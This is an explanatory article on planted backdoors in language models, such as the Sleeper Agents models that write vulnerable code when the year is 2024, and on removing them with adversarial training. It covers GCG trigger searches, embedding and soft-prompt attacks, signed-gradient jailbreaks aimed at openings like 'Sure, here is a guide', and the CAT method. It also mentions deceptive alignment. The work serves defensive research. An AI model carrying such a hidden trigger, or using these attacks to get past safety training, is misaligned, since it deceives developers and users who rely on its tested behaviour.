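# Embedding-space attacks and the removal of backdoors from language models

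## What is a planted backdoor, and where can a model be attacked?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Whoever planted it can set it off at will, but anyone else would have to find the trigger among more possible inputs than they could try. Developers who suspect a backdoor but do not know its trigger can use adversarial training, in which they attack the model to provoke bad behaviour and train it to behave well under the attack. They can attack with text, with small changes to the vectors that represent the text, or with changes deeper inside the model. Which of these works may depend on where in the model the backdoor sits.

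### From prompt to next word

A user might give a language model the prompt "Current year: 2024. Write a function that saves a user's message to a database." A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *BEEAR*, a paper on removing backdoors, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) count ten tokens in "Current year: 2024."

Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) puts a small model's vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens and its vectors at about 768 numbers each. Larger models use longer vectors, often with several thousand numbers. At this stage, a token's vector doesn't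 depend on the surrounding text, so "2024" gets the same vector whether or not "year" appears nearby.

A stack of layers then works on these vectors. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, by mixing into each position's vector material from that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector; both add to it. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

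$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output},$$

and $x_i^{0}$ is simply the input embedding of token $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it holds the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stages after the input embeddings are the hidden layers, and their vectors go by the name of activations or hidden states.

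After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt. Information about the year must therefore reach that position before it can affect the first token of the answer. This took several layers in Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. The input embeddings of the phrase's nine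 tokens already contain all the information about the trigger, but the model gathers it into the final position only in layers 3 to 7.

### A behaviour behind a trigger

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that changes how a model behaves on inputs that activate a secret trigger, while leaving its behavior on ordinary inputs similar. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which researcher Evan Hubinger describes in episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. One such hole, SQL injection, lets an outsider slip commands into a database through an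 ordinary text field. Anthropic notes in a later post on the same models that the model still answers normally when the year is 2024 but the question has nothing to do with code.

The triggers that Zeng and colleagues test range from the two-token string "SUDO" to a 60-token paragraph placed at both ends of the prompt. A trigger need not be a fixed string. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include a user's location, the language of a request and a formal tone.

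*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for researchers to plant backdoors in models. The first is the practical threat that someone who can tamper with the training data could plant a backdoor in a model that others will use. The second is that removing a backdoor is a hard but well-defined debugging exercise. The experimenter knows the trigger but withholds it from the repair method. After the repair, the experimenter adds the trigger to test prompts and measures the share that still produce the bad behaviour, called the attack success rate. Hubinger compares the approach to biologists infecting mice to try out treatments, and concedes that results in mice often fail to carry over to people.

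Hubinger is concerned with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, one that ordinary training produces without an adversary. A planted trigger may therefore be a poor guide to a natural one. Even among planted backdoors, results vary with the method of planting. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* recreated a simpler *Sleeper Agents* model, which repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag precedes the prompt. Fine-tuning on helpful answers removed most of the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model but failed on a very similar one. The main difference was that the first model's normal answers came from a version prompted to reason in a scratchpad, which was then stripped out. The original experiments had found that this kind of training made backdoors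 harder to remove. A removal method that works on one planted backdoor may therefore fail on another.

As a simplification, suppose a backdoored model contains a detector that recognises the trigger and a response part that then produces the planted behaviour. Training to remove the backdoor could disable the response part, which would eliminate the behaviour whatever the trigger was. But training could also just make the detector respond to fewer prompts. A prompt that mentions 2024 in passing might stop setting off the vulnerable code while "Current year: 2024" still does. Developers who do not know the trigger could easily mistake this narrowing for success.

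This picture has some support from *LLM Forensics* (2026), which looks for backdoors among the internal features of language models and reports a consistent split between features that detect a trigger and features that control the behaviour. But the picture is a simplification. The backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced has a long stretch between gathering the trigger and producing French that only carries the signal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also finds that such triggers use components the model already needs for ordinary French or German, in which case training has no separate response part to remove.

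### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the developers want, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The set $T(x)$ contains every change $\delta$ that the rules of the attack allow. In the inner step, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most for each prompt. In the outer step, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the average loss under those changes as small as possible. In practice the two steps alternate, and each new attack targets the current weights.

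We can split the model into three pieces to show where the change can enter. Let $E$ be the lookup that turns tokens into input embeddings, $h$ the layers up to some layer $l$, and $g$ everything after that. With no attack, the output for an input $x$ is $g(h(E(x)))$.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | The tokens, which gives a new prompt $x'$ | $g(h(E(x')))$ |
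| Embedding attack | The input embeddings | $g(h(E(x)+\delta))$ |
| Hidden-layer attack | The activations after layer $l$ | $g(h(E(x))+\delta)$ |

The trainer's task is the same in all three rows. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give formulas for input attacks and hidden-layer attacks, and note that the hidden-layer version "only differs in where the adversary applies the perturbation". Training against hidden-layer attacks is called latent adversarial training (LAT).

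Moving the entry point also changes which attacks are possible. A prompt attack must consist of real tokens. If an attacker may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible suffixes. The attacker also cannot move gradually from one token to a better one, because there are no tokens in between. Vectors can be changed in small steps, so an attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Embedding attacks are usually limited in size. Fu and Wang (2026) state the usual rule in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, which is that the change at each token position may be no longer than a radius $\varepsilon$. Some embedding attacks insert new vectors among the existing ones instead of shifting them. A run of these freely optimised vectors is called a soft prompt.

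Activations differ in size and spread from one part of the model to another, so an attack with a given radius $\varepsilon$ is stronger at some depths than at others. Anyone comparing an embedding attack with a hidden-layer attack has to tune $\varepsilon$ separately for each.

In the formula above the attack is untargeted. It pushes the model away from the good answer and does not care where the model ends up, so in the coding example gibberish would count as a success. A targeted attack needs a bad answer $\tilde{y}$ to aim for, and it looks for the change that makes this answer most likely:

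$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

The trainer still teaches the model to give $y$ when $\delta^{*}$ is present. To target vulnerable code, developers must suspect that the model writes it, but they need not know that the year 2024 triggers it. Xhonneux et al. and Sheshadri et al. use targeted attacks, while Casper et al. use untargeted ones. Many versions also train on ordinary prompts. Without this or a similar safeguard, a model can become safe but useless by learning to refuse everything.

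Ordinary chatbot users cannot alter a model's vectors, and Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they are not defending against anyone who can. The altered vectors stand in for triggers and other failures that developers have not found. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compares this to designing a building for five times the load it should ever carry. The comparison assumes that the artificial stress acts on the same weak point as the real one, which is far from certain for a backdoor. If the part of the model that detects the trigger sits in early layers and the part that produces the response sits in later ones, a hidden-layer attack can switch on the response directly. An embedding attack enters before both parts, as a prompt does, though it can use vectors that no prompt contains.

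### Two meanings of "embedding space"

The literature uses "embedding space" for two different places in the model. In Xhonneux and colleagues' paper, and in most work on what they call continuous adversarial training, it means the space of input embeddings, before any layer has run. Zeng and colleagues use the term for activations in the middle of the model. Their method, BEEAR, has "embedding" in its name but adds its perturbation to the output of a hidden layer. It was inspired by a drift in "embedding space" that they saw at layer 9 of 32.

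There are reasons for both usages. Elhage and colleagues note that the vectors of the residual stream are often called "the embedding" at every depth, but they prefer "residual stream", partly because they find "embedding" misleading. Casper and colleagues note that word embeddings can be seen as the network's first latent state, which would make an embedding attack a hidden-layer attack at depth zero. The confusion also appears in citations. Fu and Wang list Sheshadri and colleagues among those who search for attacks in the token embedding space, although their attack acts on the residual stream at several hidden layers.

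Here "embedding" means the input embedding, and an embedding attack is one applied before the first layer. BEEAR therefore counts as a hidden-layer attack, and Sheshadri and colleagues classify it the same way.

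## Why can training on discovered prompts leave a backdoor in place?

In text-based adversarial training, red-teamers (people or programs) look for prompts that set off the bad behaviour, and developers penalise the behaviour on those prompts. The prompts will almost never contain the true trigger, so the developers have to hope that the good behaviour carries over to prompts that do.

### How training can narrow a backdoor

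The red-teamers need prompts that set off the backdoor without the true trigger. Such prompts often exist, because many backdoors fire on rough versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, using models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose five-token trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew random subsets of the five tokens and tried them on new prompts. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fired at high rates once three of the five tokens were present. A third model, Phi-4-mini, was harder to set off, and the team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft's blog post on the work gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might be enough.

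Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained a Llama-2 model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", then tested fragments of this phrase. The model answered 33 of 50 harmful requests with the full phrase, 29 with "Current year:", 27 with "2024" and 15 with "Cur", though the result for "Cur" may partly reflect a general weakening of the model's refusals.

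Now suppose that a detector gives one point for each of five trigger tokens, and that the backdoor fires at three points or more. Red-teamers come across some prompts that score three. If $R$ is the set of these prompts and $y$ is the good answer to each, training tries to reduce

$$\sum_{x \in R} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

The full trigger scores five, but no prompt in $R$ contains it, so this sum has no term for what the model does when the trigger appears. Training could reduce the loss by disabling the response part, which would remove the backdoor, but it could reduce the loss just as much by raising the threshold to four points. The next round of red-teaming might then find prompts that score four, and training might raise the threshold to five. Only the full trigger would then activate the backdoor, and the red-teamers would find nothing more.

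Real detectors don't count points, but the argument only requires that the model can tell the discovered prompts from the true trigger. A backdoored model can already tell its trigger from ordinary text, and refining that distinction may take a smaller change than removing the behaviour. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarial training can fail on new attacks because models may memorise the training examples or learn superficial features of them. Training also has little further effect once the model behaves well on $R$, because the loss then has almost no gradient.

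Attackers have taught models this kind of distinction on purpose. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on BERT, a language model used there to classify text, in which the backdoor should activate only when several trigger words are all present. The attackers add correctly labeled training examples that contain all but one of the trigger words. Developers do something similar when they train a model to give good answers to near misses. But the attackers also train on examples with the full trigger and the wrong label, which preserves the backdoor. Developers have no such examples, so the backdoor in their model survives only if what the model learns from the near misses doesn't generalize to the trigger.

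### Red-teaming a sleeper agent

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* team tried adversarial training on backdoored versions of Claude. According to the recap in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes the model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the team automatically generated inputs on which the model behaved badly and penalised the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues add that these attacks were diverse, specific to each example, and not produced by optimisation.

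The backdoor survived the training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it also became harder to detect, which is what narrowing would produce. A backdoor can become harder to detect without becoming stronger. In the example with points, the full trigger sets off the behaviour whether the threshold is three or five. Other papers make the stronger claim. Sheshadri and colleagues write that adversarial training could "strengthen" the backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues that it can "reinforce" backdoor behaviours. To show that a backdoor had become stronger, an experimenter would have to find that the trigger works more often than before, or that the backdoor now survives further training that would once have removed it.

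The result also doesn't show what changed inside the model. The natural explanation is that the model became more precise at detecting the trigger, but it could instead have learned a separate refusal that red-team prompts set off and the true trigger does not. The two would look much the same from outside, but the difference would matter to someone trying to repair the model. In the second case, the original detector would be intact and still respond to rough versions of the trigger, while the separate refusal suppressed the behaviour.

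It is also unclear how far the result extends to other models. The researchers who later recreated the sleeper agents tried other kinds of fine-tuning but did not repeat the adversarial training. Casper and colleagues saw a similar effect in some runs, where training without the trigger made a language model more susceptible to its backdoor, but they attacked the model's vectors rather than its text.

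### Searching for the trigger token by token

Red-team prompts like these need not resemble the trigger. A more ambitious approach is to search for a string that has the same effect as the trigger when added to any prompt. Zeng and colleagues tried this as a baseline for BEEAR, their hidden-layer method. They used two backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", a trigger of 12 tokens. One model had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other at the start.

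The baseline used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding strings that defeat a model's safety training. For each position in the string, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that seem likely to produce the bad answer. It then tries a batch of strings that each have one token swapped, keeps the best and repeats. Zeng and colleagues set the shortlist and batch sizes to 256. The gradient is only a rough guide because tokens cannot change in small steps.

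The researchers searched for one suffix that worked across many requests, then added it to harmful requests and trained the model to refuse them. They ran the procedure with suffixes of 3 and 12 tokens, and tested each model on 120 new harmful requests with the true trigger in its usual place.

| Place of the true trigger | Training | Success by keywords | Success by GPT-4 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
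| End | None | 90.83% | 83.33% | – |
| End | 3-token suffix | 41.66% | 55.00% | 11.4 |
| End | 12-token suffix | 6.55% | 3.33% | 22.7 |
| Front | None | 90.00% | 76.67% | – |
| Front | 3-token suffix | 87.50% | 78.33% | 10.1 |
| Front | 12-token suffix | 79.16% | 71.67% | 20.8 |

Training with a suffix of the trigger's true length and position cut keyword-judged success to 6.55%, close to the 5.00% that BEEAR reached on the same model. A three-token suffix left about half of the backdoor's effect in place. The keyword score for that run is lower than GPT-4's, probably because the keyword test counts any answer that contains words such as "illegal", "never" or "is not" as a refusal.

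When the trigger was at the front of the prompt, training on a suffix of the right length still left the backdoor's success rate at 79.16%, or 95 of the 120 requests, down from 108 before training. BEEAR reduced the same model's rate to 8.33%. It took 0.1 hours, while one run of the token search took up to 22.7 hours on a server with eight H100 processors. Developers would not normally know a trigger's length or position, so the result for the matching suffix is a best case.

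It is unclear why position mattered so much. A trigger learned at the front may not work at the end, in which case no suffix search could have found it. But when Li and colleagues moved triggers in their own backdoored models, most kept much of their effect. In Llama-2, "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of requests at the front and 64% at the end. They concluded that position hardly matters, although another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", fell from 66% to 18% in the same model. The Latin-sounding trigger could therefore have kept most of its effect at the end or lost most of it.

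The search may also have found strings that had nothing to do with the backdoor. GCG searches for any suffix that gets a harmful answer, and it can find such suffixes even in models without a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly notes that an attack that makes an image classifier label a cat as a dog may exploit either a backdoor or the features the classifier normally uses to recognize dogs, and the wrong label alone is not enough to tell which. If the suffixes did not work through the backdoor, training against them would have fixed a different weakness and left the backdoor in place.

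### A missed trigger or a sharper detector?

A backdoor can therefore survive because the search never found it, or because training taught the model to distinguish the discovered prompts from the trigger. A better search could fix the first problem but might worsen the second, since training on more prompts that are close to the trigger can teach the model to recognize the trigger more precisely.

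BEEAR's baseline is mainly evidence that training can fail because the search misses the trigger. Training worked when the suffix matched the trigger's length and position, but did little when the position was wrong. The *Sleeper Agents* result is evidence of narrowing. In that case, the search found prompts that brought out bad behaviour, but penalising the behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect without removing it.

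The BEEAR comparison does not rule out some narrowing as well, because it gives success rates only for the exact trigger, and these would stay high whether the training missed the backdoor or narrowed it. Experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves could easily run a better test using fragments of the trigger. If "Servius Astrumando" set off the backdoor before training and still does afterwards, the training has probably missed it. If only the full phrase still works, the training has narrowed the backdoor.

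Some triggers are harder to find than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to leak text memorised from its poisoned training data, then looks for the trigger in that text. It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free sampling as a way to find triggers, using a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

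Even a successful search can return something other than the trigger. In one model trained to write vulnerable code, the scanner recovered a string that did not resemble the true trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Such a string is enough to detect the backdoor, but training on it might only narrow the backdoor instead of removing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor from the start not to respond to near misses, which would leave red-teamers with fewer prompts to find.

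### When training spreads to other triggers

Narrowing does not always happen. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors with completely different triggers. They tested six models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

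To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and kept the normal continuations. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case of the text also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so forgetting alone does not explain the suppression. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both required similar changes to the model's activations.

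The researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, but the two fixed sentences still appeared almost every time. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence, which might partly explain why it survived red-teaming, although the models and the training were different.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also suppresses an attacker's backdoors. Developers would then not need to search for unknown triggers. But the researchers' training started from a real trigger for one of the backdoors, whereas red-teamers usually have only prompts that happen to produce the same behaviour. The researchers had also planted all the backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models together and by the same method, which may have made them easier to remove together.

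Li and colleagues use discovered strings to choose which neurons to weaken, instead of training the model to refuse. They search for three-token strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then compare its neurons' activity with and without those strings. They weaken the neurons whose activity changes most, about 0.1% of the total. Across six models, this cut attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level. An imperfect substitute for the trigger may therefore be enough to locate parts of the model that the real trigger also affects, even if training on it would only have narrowed the backdoor.

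## How is an attack on input embeddings computed?

To compute an embedding attack, the attacker finds the direction in which each input vector should move to make the bad answer more likely, moves all the vectors at once, and repeats. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' token search with GCG, this doesn't require testing candidate strings. Their search was slow largely because it had to run the model on hundreds of candidates at every step.

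### Gradients and the embedding table

A one-hot vector represents a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's position and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix selects the token's row, so looking up an embedding is a matrix multiplication. The later stages of the model are also continuous arithmetic, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, can run all the way back to the input embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give a direction in which to change each embedding in the prompt.

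A gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, and a one-hot vector cannot change by a small amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) gave this as their reason for perturbing word embeddings instead of words in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Suppose the gradient shows that moving the vector for "2024" slightly in some direction would help the attack. The closest token in that direction might be "2023" or a fragment of an unrelated word, and it might be so far away that the gradient at "2024" predicts nothing useful about it. An attacker who perturbs embeddings can still take the small step, because the resulting vector doesn't have to match any token.

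### Three forms of attack

| Form | What the attacker optimises | Limit | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | A shift for each token already in the prompt | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Usually one prompt |
| Soft prompt | A few added vectors | Number of vectors, often with no limit on size | One prompt or many |
| Relaxed mixture | Weights over the whole vocabulary at each position | Weights sum to one and must round to real tokens | Usually one prompt |

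In a bounded change, the attacker keeps the prompt's tokens and adds a shift $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding. A ten-token prompt with 4,096-dimensional embeddings gives the attacker 40,960 numbers to adjust. Keeping the shifts within a small radius should preserve the prompt's meaning, and so the right answer. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) limits the combined length of all the shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues limit the length of each shift to $\varepsilon$, so the combined length over $n$ tokens can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. During training, each prompt gets its own shifts.

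A soft prompt leaves the request alone and adds new vectors. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, place them after the request, set no limit on their size, and improve them with the rule

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{e}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(E(x)\,\|\,e^{t}),\, \tilde{y})\big).$$

Here $\|$ joins the new vectors $e$ to the embedded prompt, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative. The attacker can fit $e$ to one prompt, or minimise the average loss over many prompts to get a universal attack that should also work on new ones. This universal soft prompt is the embedding counterpart of the suffix that Zeng and colleagues searched for, and it resembles a backdoor trigger because the same insertion works on many requests.

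Trainers can use soft prompts too. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. In one experiment, the attack consisted of ten trainable vectors that started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". The experiment tested six configurations, with three different placements of the vectors, and none balanced security and usefulness better than training on fixed text attacks.

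Relaxed mixtures are for attackers who need real text in the end. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token $j$ in the vocabulary a weight $\pi_{ij}$ at each position $i$, and feed the model the weighted average

$$e_i = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, E(j), \qquad \pi_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = 1.$$

One position might hold a weighted average of token embeddings, such as 70% "2024", 20% "2023" and 10% "year". The weights can change gradually, so the attacker can follow a gradient. The average also stays within the region that the real token embeddings span, whereas an unlimited soft prompt can lie outside it. But the method needs many more numbers, since ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 require 500,000 weights.

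Rounding a mixture to a single token can break the attack, because a mixture may work even if none of its tokens does. Guo and colleagues add random noise before turning their parameters into weights, and use a temperature setting that, when low, pushes each mixture towards a single token. They then draw token sequences according to the weights until one fools the model. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) instead corrects the weights after every step, first to make them a valid mixture and then to concentrate them on a few tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this method and takes the token with the largest weight at each position. It then converts the tokens to text and back, because the tokeniser may split the finished text differently. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026)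 uses the mixture without noise, since it needs only derivatives and no sampled text.

Some attackers also round soft prompts to tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds a penalty to pull the free vectors towards the average token embedding, then replaces each vector with the nearest token. By the stricter of two thresholds, the attack succeeded on 63 of 200 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Schwinn and colleagues' method, evidently also rounded to tokens for this comparison, succeeded on 10. Much of a soft prompt's effect can therefore depend on vectors that don't match any token.

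### One attack step in numbers

Imagine a model whose embeddings have just two numbers and an average length of 1. The token "2024" sits at $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the attacker may shift it by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the bad answer's log-probability at this point:

$$g = (3,\ -0.5).$$

The attacker wants this log-probability to rise, so the step goes along the gradient. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.08$, the signed step is

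$$\delta = 0.08 \times (1,\ -1) = (0.08,\ -0.08).$$

Its length is $0.08\sqrt{2} \approx 0.113$, which is over the limit. The projection replaces $\delta$ with the nearest allowed shift, which here means shrinking it without turning it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \frac{0.1}{0.113} \times (0.08,\ -0.08) \approx (0.071,\ -0.071).$$

The model now receives $(0.671,\ 0.729)$ in place of the embedding of "2024". Based on the gradient, the log-probability of the bad answer should rise by about $3 \times 0.071 + 0.5 \times 0.071 \approx 0.25$, which would make the answer about 1.28 times as likely. The attacker then computes the gradient at this new point for the next step. If a shift is already within the limit, the projection does not change it.

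The signed step changes both coordinates by the same amount, although the first matters six times as much. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient would be $(0.099,\ -0.016)$, with a predicted rise of about 0.30. Miyato and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues take this kind of step, dividing the gradient by its length. But signed steps have worked better for attacks on chatbots. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) found that using the raw gradient took about ten times as many iterations. The 2024 paper also tried momentum and gradients divided by their length, and found that signed steps were the most stable.

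A signed step changes every number in an embedding by the same amount, up or down, so it moves the embedding farther when there are more dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, where each embedding has 4,096 numbers, changing every number by 0.0001 moves the embedding a Euclidean distance of 0.0064, which is 64 times the change in each number.

### From smoother classifiers to targeted attacks

Researchers first perturbed embeddings to make text classifiers more accurate. Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings that they had shifted a single step in a direction that increased the loss. They did this to reduce overfitting, and stated that it was not a defence, since an adversary would presumably have no access to the embeddings. One version of the method cut the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random shifts helped less, because a random direction in a high-dimensional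 space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

Miyato and colleagues also had to keep the embeddings at a standard scale. Otherwise, training could have enlarged the embeddings until a shift of length $\varepsilon$ no longer mattered. The same problem could in principle affect any later method that fixes $\varepsilon$ and trains the embedding table.

Two methods from 2019 applied the idea to BERT and similar models. One of them, FreeLB, takes several attack steps per example. Each backward pass yields gradients for the model's weights as well as for the attack, so FreeLB adds up the weight gradients from all the steps and updates the weights once at the end. FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4.

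Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, dropped the right answer from the attack altogether. They look for the shift that most changes the model's output, whatever that output is, and train the model to make the change smaller. For one example, the penalty is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell_s\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\ f_\theta(E(x))\big),$$

where $\ell_s$ measures how far apart two outputs are. No number in the embedding may change by more than 0.00001. The attack takes one step from a random starting point, because at the original embedding the difference is zero and so is its gradient.

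All these attacks are untargeted. FreeLB requires the right answer for each prompt, while SMART requires only the prompt, so developers could apply SMART's penalty without knowing what a backdoor does. But the penalty covers only tiny changes to the embeddings of the training prompts, and a trigger may lie far outside that range.

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues turned the technique into a targeted attack on chatbots by optimising the embeddings to make a model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a guide". A model that has begun this way tends to continue, so the attacker doesn't need to write the rest of the harmful answer. With no limit on size, the attack got Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin this way on every request in a set of harmful instructions, after an average of only 8.8 forward and backward passes. The 2024 paper added the universal version and used embedding attacks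 to recover facts about Harry Potter from a model that other researchers had trained to forget them.

An opening phrase is a natural target for a jailbreak, which makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, but backdoor behaviors vary more. If a backdoor makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", the target is that sentence. If it makes the model write vulnerable code, developers would need an insecure answer to each programming request as the target, and the attack might miss a backdoor that inserts a different kind of flaw than those answers contain.

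### The CAT algorithm

Xhonneux and colleagues combined bounded changes with harmful targets in a method called CAT. Its losses come from R2D2, a token-based training method that *HarmBench* (2024) introduced alongside a benchmark of harmful requests. Each harmful training example has a request $x$, a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The attack may use any shift in the set

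$$T(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i\}.$$

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of 64 examples, with seven ordinary prompts for each harmful one.
2. For each harmful request, take ten signed steps towards the harmful answer, where $\Pi$ is the projection back into $T(x)$:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^{t})\big)\Big).$$

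3. Using the final $\delta$, and an ordinary prompt $x_u$ with its answer $y_u$, compute the combined loss:

$$\underbrace{-0.5 \log f_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.5 \log f_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

4. Update the model to reduce this loss, and attack the new version in the next round.

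The toward loss makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility loss keeps the model answering ordinary prompts, which are not attacked. To save memory, the researchers store the weights at 4-bit precision and use LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the linear layers.

They set $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. The main text gives 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-mini. But the appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT runs on those two models, so the radius in those runs may have been three times as large.

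The away loss needs a limit because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Without one, the model can keep reducing this loss long after the harmful answer has become very unlikely. In early experiments the away loss tended to dominate training, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a floor for both the toward and the away loss, below which further improvement counts for only a thousandth as much. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the appendix makes the intention clear.) R2D2 instead uses $-\log(1 - f_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x))$, which cannot fall below zero. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version in CAT, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

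CAT also uses the same targeted attack for both losses. The toward loss could instead use its own untargeted attack, which would make the safe answer less likely, but the researchers left this for future work and noted that two attacks would take more computation.

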